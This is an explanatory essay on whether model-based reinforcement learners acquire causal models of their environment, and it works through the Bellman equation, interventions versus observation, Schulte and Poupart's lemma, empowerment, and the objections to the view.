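# Model-based reinforcement learning as learning a causal model of the environment: what the claim means and how it is tested

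## Learning from reward, with and without a model, and what makes a model causal

In reinforcement learning, an animal, a person or a computer program tries actions, receives rewards of different sizes, and comes to favour the actions that bring more. Researchers divide the ways of doing this into two families. In model-free learning, the learner learns how good each action has turned out to be, without storing what the action leads to. In model-based learning, it learns what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and computes the value of its actions from both.

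The distinction between model-free and model-based learning is older than the computer programs that now use it. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), the psychologists Gershman, Markman and Otto traced model-free learning to Edward Thorndike's 1911 law of effect, the principle that animals repeat whatever has brought them reward. They traced model-based learning to Edward Tolman's 1948 proposal that animals have a "cognitive map", an internal model of their surroundings that they use to plan their way to a goal. They also described the model-based learner, in terms that are now common, as favouring actions that "causally lead to reward" according to its internal model.

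Many writers hold that a model-based learner acquires a causal model of its environment, meaning knowledge of what causes what, while others hold that it acquires only a good set of predictions. Evaluating these views requires knowing exactly what a model-based learner stores and what a set of predictions must be able to do to count as causal.

### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory is based on the Markov decision process, a description of the learner's problem that *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines with five parts. The first two are the set of states the learner can be in and the set of actions it can take. The third is the transition probabilities, P(s'|s,a), which give the probability that the next state is s' when the learner takes action a in state s. The fourth is the expected reward in each state, R(s). The fifth is a discount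 factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step it is delayed.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the future depends on the past only through the present state and action. Backgammon satisfies this assumption because the board and the dice determine what can happen next, however the pieces got there. Poker does not satisfy it if the state includes only the cards a player can see, because the other players' hidden cards affect what happens next and their earlier bets are evidence about those cards.

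A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that a learner can expect if it follows that policy, and the learner's task is to find a policy with the highest value. What makes the task manageable is that values are linked from one step to the next. The best value obtainable from a state is the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state:

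V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s'|s,a) [R(s') + γV(s')],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This is a form of the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Both families of learner exploit it, and they differ in what they need to have stored in order to do so.

### Two ways to value a lever

Suppose a learner faces two levers. The left lever leads to a red room and then to box 1, which holds a reward worth 10. The right lever leads to a blue room and then to box 2, which holds a reward worth 2. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

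A model-free learner keeps one number for each action in each state, written Q(s,a), its running estimate of how much reward will follow. Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, adjusts the number after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)].

Here r is the reward just received, max Q(s',a') is the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus the learner's previous estimate. The update adds a fraction α of this error to the estimate.

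Suppose α = 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. On the first trip to the left, pulling the lever brings no reward and leads to a room whose estimate is still 0, so the lever's estimate stays at 0. Opening box 1 then raises the estimate for that action to 5. On the second trip, the lever leads to a room whose estimate is now 5, so the lever's estimate rises to 2.5. On the third trip it rises to 5. The effect of the reward moves back along the path one step per visit, and the estimates for the two levers eventually approach 10 and 2. Carvalho and colleagues note that the estimates are certain to converge on the true values if the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. The learner never records that the left lever leads to the red room.

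A model-based learner does record that. From its trips it estimates a transition model (the left lever leads to the red room, which leads to box 1, and likewise on the right) and, separately, what each box is worth. It then applies the Bellman equation to these estimates to value the levers. Box 1 is worth 10, so the red room and therefore the left lever are also worth 10. By the same calculation, the right lever is worth 2. So far, an observer could not tell the two learners apart, because both go left.

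Now an experimenter puts the learner directly into the rooms, without the levers. The learner repeatedly finds box 1 in the red room empty, while box 2 in the blue room still holds its reward of 2. Then the learner returns to the levers.

The model-free learner has lowered its estimate for opening box 1 to 0. But Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken in the state just left, and the learner has not pulled either lever since. Its estimates for the levers are still 10 and 2, so it pulls the left one, which leads to box 1. Repeating this path lowers the left lever's estimate to 5 after one pull, 2.5 after two and 1.25 after three. That is below the right lever's 2, so the learner then switches to the right lever. The model-based learner has changed only one entry, the value of box 1. When it recomputes the levers' values, it gets 0 and 2, so it chooses the right lever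 immediately.

The general reason, according to Gershman and colleagues, is that a model-free method can pass information only along paths the learner has travelled, while a model-based method spreads a change to every state and action it affects. Carvalho and colleagues make the same point in terms of locality. When a route closes or an outcome loses its worth, the environment changes locally, and a model usually needs only a local change to match. A table of long-run values must change at every entry whose value depended on later reaching the altered place.

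The drawback of planning with a model is the computation it requires. Value iteration, the method Carvalho and colleagues describe for solving the Bellman equation, sweeps through all the states repeatedly, and the work in each sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, each sweep takes about 4 million steps. Programs that play Go avoid most of this work by searching forward only from the current position. A model-free learner only has to look up a number, but it needs far more experience to get that number right.

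The test with the emptied box is a reward revaluation, in which the value of an outcome changes and the learner must adjust its earlier choices without repeating them. In a transition revaluation, the rewards stay the same but the states lead to different outcomes. In the lever example, the learner would be placed in the rooms and find that the red room now leads to box 2 and the blue room to box 1. A model-based learner would then value the levers at 2 and 10, while a model-free learner would still value them at 10 and 2.

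### Seeing and doing

A model-based learner has a model of its environment, which a model-free learner lacks. That model may not be causal, because a prediction can be accurate and still be a bad guide to action. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of visits to the doctor, which are correlated with illness even though staying away doesn't make anyone healthier.

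A second invented case makes the difference exact. A box contains a hidden timer that is on half the time. When the timer is on, a light comes on with probability 0.9, and food arrives with probability 0.9. When it is off, each happens with probability 0.1. Given the timer's state, light and food are independent.

Someone who watches the box will find the light an excellent sign of food. If the light is on, the timer is on with probability 0.9, so food arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the light is off, the figure is 0.18. Now suppose that the watcher wires up a switch and turns on the light by hand. The timer is unaffected and is still on half the time, so food arrives with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is how often it arrives anyway. In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced,

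P(food|light) = 0.82, but P(food|do(light)) = 0.5.

The expression do(x) stands for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The timer is a confounder, a common cause of two things, so one predicts the other without causing it.

A causal graph is a diagram of such a situation. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and they never form a loop. The graph for the box has one arrow from timer to light and one from timer to food. Each variable comes with its probabilities given its direct causes, and the product of these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

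P(timer, light, food) = P(timer) × P(light|timer) × P(food|timer).

To compute the effect of an intervention on the light, one deletes the arrows that point into it and drops the factor P(light|timer). This leaves P(timer) × P(food|timer), which gives the 0.5. When one only sees the light, the arrow from the timer stays in place, so the light still gives information about the timer. If the watcher could also see the timer, seeing the light and setting it would lead to the same prediction. With the timer on, for example, food comes with probability 0.9 whether the light came on by itself or was switched on by hand. Schulte and Poupart prove more generally that seeing a variable and setting it lead to the same predictions once one knows all its direct causes.

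The graph adds information that observation alone cannot supply. Imagine another box, in which the light itself releases the food with probability 0.82 and food comes with probability 0.18 when the light is off. If the light is on half the time, an observer who cannot see inside will record the same frequencies from both boxes, however long they watch. But switching on the light makes food more likely only in the second box.

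Confounding can reverse the ranking of two treatments as well as exaggerate an effect. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) construct an example in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. In their clinic, patients' ages are scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, and the physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everyone else. Treatment A cures every patient younger than 0.4, while treatment B cures only those younger than, say, 0.3. The clinic's records show no recoveries on treatment A, because everyone who received it was too old, and a recovery rate of 37.5 per cent on treatment B. A program that learned from the records without the ages would therefore prescribe B, even though A would cure 40 per cent of patients if everyone received it and B would cure only 30 per cent.

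The same problem arises in the Markov decision process. Its standard definition includes the transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) but leaves open whether the action is one that somebody observed or one that somebody performed. Bareinboim and colleagues show with an artificial example that the choice matters. A shop's manager decides each day whether to restock, and a hidden factor influences the manager's decision, the next day's stock and the profit. When the shelf is empty and the manager does not restock, the recorded probability of having stock the next day is 0.1. If a program makes the decision instead and does not restock in that situation, the probability is 0.82. Either set of probabilities defines a valid Markov decision process. Planning with the program's probabilities yields a rule that earns 0.82 a day, compared with the manager's 0.1. Under the recorded probabilities, every action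 appears to be worth 0.1 a day, so there is no reason to prefer the good rule to its opposite, which would earn 0.18. More data of the same kind would not help. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment of this form there is another with the same observed transition probabilities and average rewards in which actions have different effects.

So a learner can plan flawlessly with a transition model and still be wrong about the effects of its actions. Whether this can happen to a learner that gathers its own experience is a separate question.

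### Pearl's three levels

Pearl arranged questions about cause and effect on three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues match to seeing, doing and imagining. The first level, association, includes questions such as how likely food is when I see the light on. The second, intervention, includes what will happen if I switch on the light. The third, counterfactuals, includes what would have happened if I had acted otherwise. In general, complete answers at one level do not determine the answers at the level above.

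Schulte and Poupart split the top level in two. A what-if question supposes a different action from the one taken, without using the observed result. A hindsight counterfactual also takes that result into account. For the timer box, each of the four kinds of question has a different answer, although all four concern food in the absence of light.

| Question | Kind | Probability of food |
|---|---|---|
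| The light is off. Will food come? | Association | 0.18 |
| Someone switches the light off. Will food come? | Intervention | 0.5 |
| The light was on. If someone had switched it off, would food have come? | What-if counterfactual | 0.82 |
| The light was on and food came. If someone had switched the light off, would food still have come? | Hindsight counterfactual | 1 |

In the third row, the light is evidence that the timer was on, and switching off the light would not have changed the timer. In the last row, the food came, and it would have come whether or not the light was on, because the light plays no part in producing it.

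Answering such questions requires a structural causal model, not just a graph with probabilities. In this kind of model, each variable is a deterministic function of its causes, and all randomness comes from hidden background variables. The calculation has three steps: updating beliefs about the background variables based on what happened, replacing the altered variable's function with the new setting, and computing what follows. The imagined case therefore keeps the background conditions inferred from the actual one.

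### How much the claim can mean

The claim that a model-based learner learns a causal model can therefore be modest or very ambitious, depending on what its author expects the model to do.

On the modest reading, the model gives the effects of the learner's own actions, so its P(s'|s,a) equals P(s'|s,do(a)). The lever learner seems to meet this standard easily, because it pulled the levers itself and no hidden cause made it pull the left one on just those days when box 1 was full. A learner that studies somebody else's actions may not meet it. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a football or hockey player who shoots only when close to the goal and fully fit, and who scores only if the goalkeeper is unfit, which happens half the time. A coach who can see positions but not the player's fitness observes that shots from close range go in half the time. If the coach orders a shot from close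 range, the chance of a goal is only a quarter, because half the time the player is not fit to score. The player can feel an injury, and for him the chance of scoring when fit and close is one half whether one conditions on the shot or on do(shot). The player meets a condition that Schulte and Poupart call observation equivalence, and the coach does not. It requires that the policy that produced the data and the policy being learned rest on the same observations.

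A stronger reading requires the model to give the effects of interventions on any variable, including those the learner cannot set. Schulte and Poupart point out that, in the player's case, a causal graph defines the effect of injuring the player or moving the player away from the goal, as well as the effect of taking a shot. A transition model takes the state and the learner's action as inputs, and the learner sets only the action.

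The timer box shows how far apart the two readings can be. Suppose the learner is an animal that has no switch and can only go to the food tray or stay away. It learns that if it goes to the tray when the light is on, it finds food with probability 0.82. This correctly describes the effect of its own action in that situation, and the animal will feed well by relying on it. But the prediction is wrong when an experimenter turns on the light, and nothing in the animal's transition model reveals the mistake. The animal could model its own actions perfectly without knowing that the light has no effect on the food.

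The most ambitious reading adds hindsight counterfactuals. Suppose the player, fit and close to goal, passes instead of shooting, and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must have been unfit, so a shot would certainly have gone in, although its chance beforehand was one half. Schulte and Poupart show that no set of conditional probabilities is enough for such inferences in general, even when the learner has gathered all the data through its own actions. By contrast, the learner can answer what-if questions from the transition model alone if it can observe the causes of its own actions, apart from pure noise.

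A model that correctly predicts the effects of every action may still be unable to tell what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a casino has two slot machines, each of which pays out half the time. In one casino, a single hidden coin flip makes both machines pay or both fail. In another, heads makes only the left machine pay and tails only the right. A gambler who can play only one machine per round will learn the same transition model in both casinos, and it will give the correct odds for each machine. But after a loss on the left machine, the right one would have paid in the second casino and not in the first.

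A model that supports hindsight counterfactuals for all its variables also predicts the effects of interventions on them, and a model that predicts the effects of all interventions also predicts the effects of the learner's own actions. The reverse does not hold in either case, as the examples of the animal without a switch and the gambler show. Evidence that a learner can predict the results of its own actions therefore does not show that it understands how the environment works.

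### The questions that divide the views

The disagreement is partly over what counts as a causal model. On one view, a model learned by acting is causal because actions are interventions, and it need only capture the effects of the learner's own actions. On a second view, a table of what follows what is still only a table of predictions, no matter who produced the data, and a causal model must at least distinguish the light from the timer. On a third view, how much causal knowledge an agent needs depends on what it can do and how many different situations it must handle.

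But the views also differ over matters of fact. One is whether acting for oneself removes every confounder, or whether something hidden can still influence both a learner's choices and their results. Another is whether a learner adjusts to an emptied box because it has stored the separate links from lever to room and from room to box. It might instead have stored a successor representation, a table of how often each state is expected to follow each other state, with later visits counting less. Such a table is enough to revalue the levers when a box loses its worth, so changing the links is a better test of which one the learner has stored.

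The hardest question for animals, people and programs comes from the timer box. A learner has good reason to go to the tray after seeing the light, but no more reason than usual after switching on the light itself. The question is whether it behaves differently in the two cases, and whether it can do so the first time it switches on the light, before it has learned from experience what to expect at the tray.

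## The view that a model learned by acting is a causal model

The argument for calling a learned transition model causal starts with how the learner acquired the model. The lever learner pulled the levers itself, so it recorded what happened when it acted. If a cause is something one can change to change something else, then such a record already looks like causal knowledge.

Psychologists often use the word "causal" in this sense without arguing for it. *Reinforcement Learning and Causal Models* (Gershman, 2017) contrasts a model-free system with one that learns a probabilistic causal model of its environment and plans with it. *Learning latent structure* (Gershman and Niv, 2010) likewise treats a task's transitions as how actions cause changes of state. In this sense, a model is causal because its inputs include actions. A model can easily meet this condition and still be wrong about the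 effects of those actions, as the shop manager's records were about restocking.

### Hidden causes

Gershman also uses the word for something more demanding, the inference of hidden causes. Often a learner can't see the state it is in and has to infer it from its observations. The hidden state can be treated as the cause of those observations, so the learner is inferring a cause from its effects. Gershman and Niv are interested in such structure because standard reinforcement learning algorithms learn "pitifully slowly" in situations with many stimuli and actions, while people and animals do much better. They suggest that people and animals do so by exploiting the structure of the task.

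A learner of this kind keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and revises it after each action and observation. In simplified form, the rule is

new belief in z' ∝ P(o'|z',a) × Σ P(z'|z,a) × old belief in z,

where z is the old hidden state, z' the new one, a the action and o' the new observation. The sum runs over the old hidden states, and the symbol ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. Notice that the probability of the observation depends on the action.

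That detail matters for the timer box. Suppose two learners have watched the box for a long time and have also pressed its light switch while the food tray was shut. Both know that food follows the light with probability 0.82 and that pressing the switch always turns on the light. Now the tray opens, and each must predict what will happen when it presses the switch.

One learner treats "light on" as a state. It has learned that pressing the switch leads to light and that light leads to food, so when it presses the switch it predicts food with probability 0.82. The other learner has a model that includes a hidden timer. When the light comes on by itself, the probability it assigns to the timer being on rises from 0.5 to 0.9. When it presses the switch, the light is no evidence about the timer, so that probability stays at 0.5 and the learner correctly predicts food with probability 0.5, even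 the first time it presses the switch with the tray open.

Both learners have a model and plan with it properly. A defender of the view can say that the first learner has the wrong states, because "light on" isn't a Markov state. What happens next depends on how the light came on. That seems right, but the difficulty is then choosing the right states. The second learner succeeds because it assumes that pressing the switch doesn't affect the timer and that food depends on the timer, not the light. It could never have established the second assumption by watching the box. A hidden-cause model can therefore satisfy the stronger reading of the claim, which requires a model to give the effects of setting variables such as the light, but it relies on assumptions that the learner already had or tested in some other way.

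### Why an agent's own data are causal

Schulte and Poupart give the argument that is missing from the looser usage. If an action and a later reward are correlated, the action may have caused the reward, the reward may have caused the action, or a confounder may have caused both. The reward cannot have caused the action, because it came later, so a confounder is the only other explanation left to rule out.

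The records must be fine-grained enough to show which event came first. Schulte and Poupart discuss a case from De Haan and colleagues (2019), in which a program learns to drive by copying a human driver, and its inputs include the brake light of the driver's own car. If the recording shows the driver braking and the light turning on at the same instant, the light predicts braking almost perfectly. A program that relies on the light will brake only if the light is already on, and so will ignore the car in front.

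Anything that confounds an action with its reward must influence the action. In online learning, the agent learns from its own interactions with the environment, and its policy computes actions from its observations. Anything that influences its choices must therefore do so through observations the agent has. This is nearly true by definition for a computer program, because its interface fixes what inputs it can receive. Schulte and Poupart grant that a person may not know what prompted a choice. The agent's model must also account for everything the agent acted on, which a partial model may fail to do.

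What remains is to show that knowing the causes of an action is enough. This is Schulte and Poupart's Lemma 1. Let a be the action and y the outcome, and let x be a set of observed facts that includes all the direct causes of the action. The lemma is that

P(y|x,a) = P(y|x,do(a)).

The proof uses only the rule for interventions in a causal graph, and it goes as follows.

1. Write u for all the variables that remain. In the graph's product formula, the action's factor is P(a|causes of a).

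2. An intervention on the action deletes that factor and leaves the others alone. Hence P(u,y,x,a) = P(u,y,x|do(a)) × P(a|causes of a).

3. The facts x include all the causes of a. So once x is given, the action's factor is a fixed number, c, whatever the values of u and y.

4. To get P(y|x,a), add up P(u,y,x,a) over all values of u, and divide by the same sum taken over all values of both u and y. By step 2, every term above and below the line contains c. It cancels, and what is left is P(y|x,do(a)).

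Informally, c measures how inclined the agent was to act as it did. If x already includes everything that shaped this inclination, then the fact that the agent acted gives no further information about the world.

The cancelling works only if c is greater than zero. An agent that never takes some action in a given situation has no data on what the action does there, so the lemma doesn't apply. Agents that explore avoid this problem. For example, an ε-greedy agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise follows its current policy, so it eventually tries every action in every situation it keeps returning to.

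Two propositions extend the lemma to reinforcement learning. The first is that if the agent observes the causes of its actions, the probabilities it estimates for rewards and next states are the probabilities under intervention. The second is that long-run values are also causal, because the Bellman equation computes them from these probabilities. Schulte and Poupart stress that the result holds whatever the true causal graph is, so the learner does not need to know the graph.

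Because the result holds for every graph, it establishes the modest reading for any agent that meets the conditions, since the agent's P(s'|s,a) then equals P(s'|s,do(a)). For the same reason, it can't help the agent find out which graph is the true one. The animal without a switch, for example, satisfies the lemma in the timer box without learning whether the light releases the food. Schulte and Poupart also note that reinforcement learning usually treats the state as a single item, while a causal model breaks it up into variables. A table of whole states has no separate variable for the light that one could imagine setting.

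A defender can reasonably reply that the animal could be given a switch. Pressing it would be another action, so the lemma would apply to it, and the animal would learn from experience that food follows with probability 0.5. In the same way, an agent can learn the effects of setting any variable that it can learn to set. But the animal has to press the switch and then visit the tray, probably many times, before its model is right about the combination.

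### Learning from one's own data and from other people's

The conditions also cover agents that learn from stored experience. Many programs train on all their past experience, including experience gathered under policies they no longer use. Those policies differed from the new one but used the same inputs, so observation equivalence holds.

Even offline learning, in which the learner receives a fixed set of data and can't act for itself, may satisfy the conditions. The Go program AlphaGo began by studying games between human masters. Schulte and Poupart count this as a safe case because Go has no hidden information, so the program could see everything on the board that the masters could. Problems arise when the people who produced the data knew something the learner doesn't. Schulte and Poupart give the example, adapted from Zhang and colleagues (2020), of a program that learns to drive from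 drone footage. The footage shows where the cars are but not their tail lights, which the filmed drivers were reacting to.

A later version of the paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), states the condition more exactly. The learner must itself be able to carry out the policy that produced the data, so its observations must include everything the policy used, though they may include more. This specifies when agents can estimate the causal effects of the interventions their policies specify, whereas *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, says more cautiously that they can "sometimes directly estimate the causal effect."

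### The athlete and the coach

The player and coach example shows where the lemma applies and where it fails. The player and the goalkeeper are each fit half the time, independently of each other. When the player is close to the goal, four situations are equally likely.

| Player | Goalkeeper | Probability | Does the player choose to shoot? | Would a shot go in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Unfit | 1/4 | Yes | Yes |
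| Fit | Fit | 1/4 | Yes | No |
| Injured | Unfit | 1/4 | No | No |
| Injured | Fit | 1/4 | No | No |

If an athlete knows he is fit, only the top two situations are possible, whether he conditions on having shot or on do(shot). Both calculations give 1/2, as the lemma implies.

The coach's two figures come from the same table. *Seeing* a shot rules out the bottom two situations and gives 1/2, while *ordering* one rules out none and gives 1/4. In terms of the proof, the player's inclination to shoot is 1 when he is fit and 0 when he is injured. The coach hasn't held the player's fitness fixed, so the inclination varies between terms of the sum and no longer cancels.

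The mistake grows when the coach plans with it. Suppose the coach considers telling the player to shoot half the time whenever he is close, whatever his fitness. Any shot ends the attack, and a pass keeps it alive with probability 1/2. Let V be the chance that an attack near the goal ends in a goal. Half the time the player shoots, and half the time he passes, after which the team is back where it was with probability 1/2. With the coach's observed figure for shots, this gives

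V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, so V = 1/3.

With the correct figure for ordered shots, it gives

V = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, so V = 1/6.

The coach expects a goal from every third attack and will get one from every sixth.

Someone who knows the player's fitness can correct the figure by taking the chance of a goal for a fit player and for an injured one, and weighting each by how common that condition is: 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4. Causal theory has many such formulas, called adjustments. Schulte and Poupart say they're not sure how useful these are to an offline learner, which by assumption can't observe the variable it would have to adjust for. They suggest that the athlete might do the calculation and pass on the result.

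### From "what if" to hindsight

The same example separates two kinds of question about actions not taken. Suppose the coach watches the player get close and hold back, and wonders what would have happened if he had shot. He held back, so he must be injured, and the chance of a goal would have been 0. The coach now has three numbers for what sounds like one question. The chance of a goal is 1/2 for a shot the coach sees, 1/4 for a shot the coach orders, and 0 for a shot the player could have taken but decided against.

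For the athlete, the three numbers are equal. Suppose he sometimes experiments by letting a mental coin flip decide whether to shoot or pass, even when he is fit and close. If he passes because of the flip, he can infer only how the coin landed, which has nothing to do with the goalkeeper. His chance of scoring had he shot is therefore 1/2, the same as his ordinary estimate for shooting when fit and close. Schulte and Poupart's result on what-if questions allows for hidden causes of this kind because they affect only the action, so the agent's choice gives no further information about the outcome.

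The athlete can't answer hindsight questions this way. A goal scored just after his pass reveals that the goalkeeper was unfit, and the goalkeeper's fitness, unlike the coin, affects whether a shot would have gone in. Before the goal, shooting was worth 1/2 and passing was worth 1/4, because a pass keeps the attack alive half the time and the next shot goes in half the time. Given the goal, shooting would have been worth 1 and passing 1/2. He can get the first pair of values from his transition model, but he needs a structural causal model to work out the second.

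Learners that keep beliefs about hidden states already do something similar when they use what they observe to guide later actions. An athlete can learn from a save that the goalkeeper is fit and use that for his next shot. Hindsight uses later evidence to reassess an earlier moment. Schulte and Poupart report that Sun and colleagues (2024) took recorded transitions, worked out what the next state would have been under a different action in the same circumstances, and added these imagined transitions to an agent's training data. The agents found good policies sooner. The most ambitious reading of the claim therefore describes a useful ability, but acting for oneself does not by itself provide it.

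### Causal knowledge as control

In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik adopts the philosopher James Woodward's idea that ordinary reinforcement learning is already a narrow form of causal learning, since it relates an agent's interventions to their outcomes. In classical conditioning, by contrast, an animal learns that one event predicts another, and its own interventions have no special role. Reinforcement learning is narrow because it typically covers only the agent's own actions and the rewards that follow, and because the agent learns to get reward rather than to find out how things are.

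Gopnik proposes to widen it by changing what the agent finds rewarding. In an idea that goes back to Klyubin and colleagues (2005), an agent seeks *empowerment*, which means that it tries to maximise the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes, whatever those outcomes are worth. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action a and an outcome s' it is

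I = Σ P(a) P(s'|a) log₂ [P(s'|a) / P(s')],

where the sum runs over all actions and outcomes and the result is in bits. It is high when the agent has many actions available and each reliably leads to something different.

The timer box shows how this measure relates to causes. For someone who only watches, the light carries about 0.32 bits of information about the food. If that person instead flips the switch at random, the switch carries one bit about the light and none about the food. An agent seeking control would therefore keep the link from switch to light and drop the one from light to food, which is causally correct. Empowerment also avoids a well-known trap for curious agents. An agent that seeks novelty can watch a television showing static forever, because static is always new. But the static offers no empowerment, because the agent's actions don't change it in a predictable way.

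Gopnik claims that an agent that learns an accurate causal model will necessarily gain empowerment, and that an agent that gains empowerment will necessarily have a more accurate causal model, if only an implicit one. This is because, on the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. Gopnik suggests that there may be no further fact about causal structure, even from a god's-eye view, beyond the many different relations in the world that support interventions. If so, a model learned by acting doesn't miss the real causal structure behind actions just because it captures only what they do.

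This is probably the best philosophical support for the view, but "necessarily" seems too strong in both directions. Someone who learns that the moon causes the tides gains no power over them. Gopnik answers that the intervention may be theoretical, since the tides would change if we could move the moon. That is reasonable as a claim about causation, but it no longer ties causal knowledge to control that an actual agent has. In the other direction, Gopnik observes that people can gain control by building things, and that whoever designed the accelerator pedal created a new causal relation between pedal and speed. A driver has all of that control but may know nothing about engines. The driver's implicit model is accurate about the pedal but leaves out everything between the pedal and the wheels.

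Evidence from young children suggests that they value control for its own sake. In experiments Carolyn Rovee-Collier reported in 1979, a ribbon joined a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so kicking moved the mobile. Three-month-olds kicked to move it, and they varied their kicks and watched the effect rather than settling on one that worked. In related studies, babies kept acting even when they only glanced at the mobile or lights to check that the action had succeeded. John Watson found in 1972 that babies smiled and cooed when their own movements produced the effect, but not when the same effect occurred regardless of what they did. A reward for seeing the mobile move would not explain that difference.

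A study of two-year-olds by Meltzoff and colleagues (2012) bears more directly on the difference between predicting and causing. The children saw a hand push a toy car against a block, and a light came on. Asked to make the light come on, they pushed the car against that block rather than another that had no effect. Other children saw the car roll into the block by itself, and the light came on. They looked towards the light when the car moved, so they had apparently learned to expect it, but they did not push the car to make it happen. Children do start to act on correlations like this at about four.

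In Gopnik's account, children first learn what their own actions do, then what other people's actions do, and finally causal relations that involve no agent. The kicking baby fits the modest reading of the claim. The two-year-old who copies the hand has gone somewhat further, by learning from someone else's intervention. Only the four-year-old has begun to treat events that happen without anyone's action as things a person could bring about, and Gopnik thinks this ability depends on the earlier learning through action.

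## The view that such a model only predicts

The opposing view is based on the equations the learner uses. Value iteration and Q-learning use ordinary conditional probabilities and averages, and neither distinguishes an action the learner performed from one it saw somebody else perform. The computation would be the same for the shop manager's records as for the learner's own, so on this view it is hard to see how the result could be causal in one case and not in the other.

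### An argument from the mathematics

Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina (2019) make this case most directly in *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem*. They distinguish a real situation, in which an agent manipulates its surroundings, from its mathematical formulation, which they argue contains only correlations. In their view, people who call the formulation's actions interventions are confusing the two.

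Their main argument is an analogy with algebra. Addition and multiplication give the same set of integers different structures. Solving a + b = c for a requires subtraction, and facts about multiplication don't help. They hold that correlation and causation are also different structures over the same variables. Causal relations run from cause to effect and hold in a context, whereas correlations have no order, since P(x,y) can be written as either P(x|y)P(y) or P(y|x)P(x). They conclude that reinforcement learning is not a causal problem, whatever situation inspired it, because it finds its policies using only correlational operations.

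Schulte and Poupart's lemma refutes this argument. It specifies when conditioning on an action and intervening on it must give the same result, even though the two operations differ in general, just as addition and multiplication differ but 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina suggest that one could make reinforcement learning causal by replacing P(s'|s,a) in the Bellman equation with P(s'|s,do(a)). Under observation equivalence, these probabilities are equal, so the replacement doesn't change the solution. The premise about order is also doubtful, since the learner's records include the order of events.

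Another reply comes from the standard formulation itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that control theory and reinforcement learning don't treat the agent's action as a random variable. They treat it as an index that selects one probability distribution from a family. On this reading, P(s'|s,a) has always meant the distribution of next states when the action is set from outside. In a 2024 version of their introduction to causal modelling, even committed advocates such as Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning as the machine-learning example of Pearl's second level, intervention.

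A narrower point about where the data came from still holds. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* with a door, a light and two buttons. The light is red 60 per cent of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person who tries the buttons, or watches other colour-blind people try them, finds that A works 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and correctly settles on A.

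Now suppose that the people at the door can see the colour and almost always press the right button. To a colour-blind observer, both buttons will seem to work almost every time. The observer can recover the correct figure only if the people at the door report the colour they saw. For button A, that figure is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Gasse and colleagues therefore label each recorded episode by whether the actions were chosen by the learner or by another agent that may have known more. They then fit a single model with hidden states to both kinds of episode, so that the learner can use the other agent's experience without treating it as equivalent to its own. The label is not part of the transition model, so a defender of the first view has to grant that whether P(s'|s,a) is causal depends on how its data were collected, which nobody could discover from the probabilities alone.

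### The environment behind the transition model

Bareinboim and colleagues generalize the objection in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. They define the environment itself as a structural causal model, in which each action, like each state and reward, is a function of its causes and of hidden background variables. A transition model is only one of the things that follow from this causal model.

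The shop example shows how one such model yields two different transition models. Stock is 1 if the shelf is full and 0 if it is empty, and the decision is 1 if someone restocks. A hidden factor e equals 1 with probability 0.9, and a second one, d, equals 1 with probability 0.1. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The functions are

decision = stock ⊕ e,

next stock = (stock or decision) ⊕ e ⊕ d.

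If the shelf is empty and the manager doesn't restock, e must be 0, so the next day's stock equals d, which is 1 with probability 0.1. If a program makes that decision instead, its choice is independent of e, so the next day's stock, e ⊕ d, is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same set of functions produces both probabilities, 0.1 and 0.82, in the shop's two decision processes.

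An ordinary Markov decision process has no function for the action, so it can't produce both. To define a decision task, Bareinboim and colleagues add a policy space and a reward function to the structural causal model, and they call the result a causal decision model. The policy space specifies which variables the agent can set and what it can observe when it sets them.

The policy space matters because the same environment can pose very different tasks depending on which policies are allowed. In one of their medical examples, a patient's initial condition is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The final treatment is also 0 or 1, and it works only if it is the opposite of the initial condition. A physician who remembers the initial condition can cure every patient, while one who looks only at the current condition can cure half. When the learner doesn't know the environment in advance, the task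 statement must also specify whether the learner watches or acts and what it may assume about the causal graph.

Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that the effects of actions don't determine what an observer would see, just as observations don't determine the effects of actions. They construct a second shop in which restocking has the same effects on the next day's stock and on average profit, but no hidden factor links the manager's decision to its results. A program that learns by acting will learn the same transition model and earn 0.82 a day in both shops, so it cannot learn what an observer would see in each.

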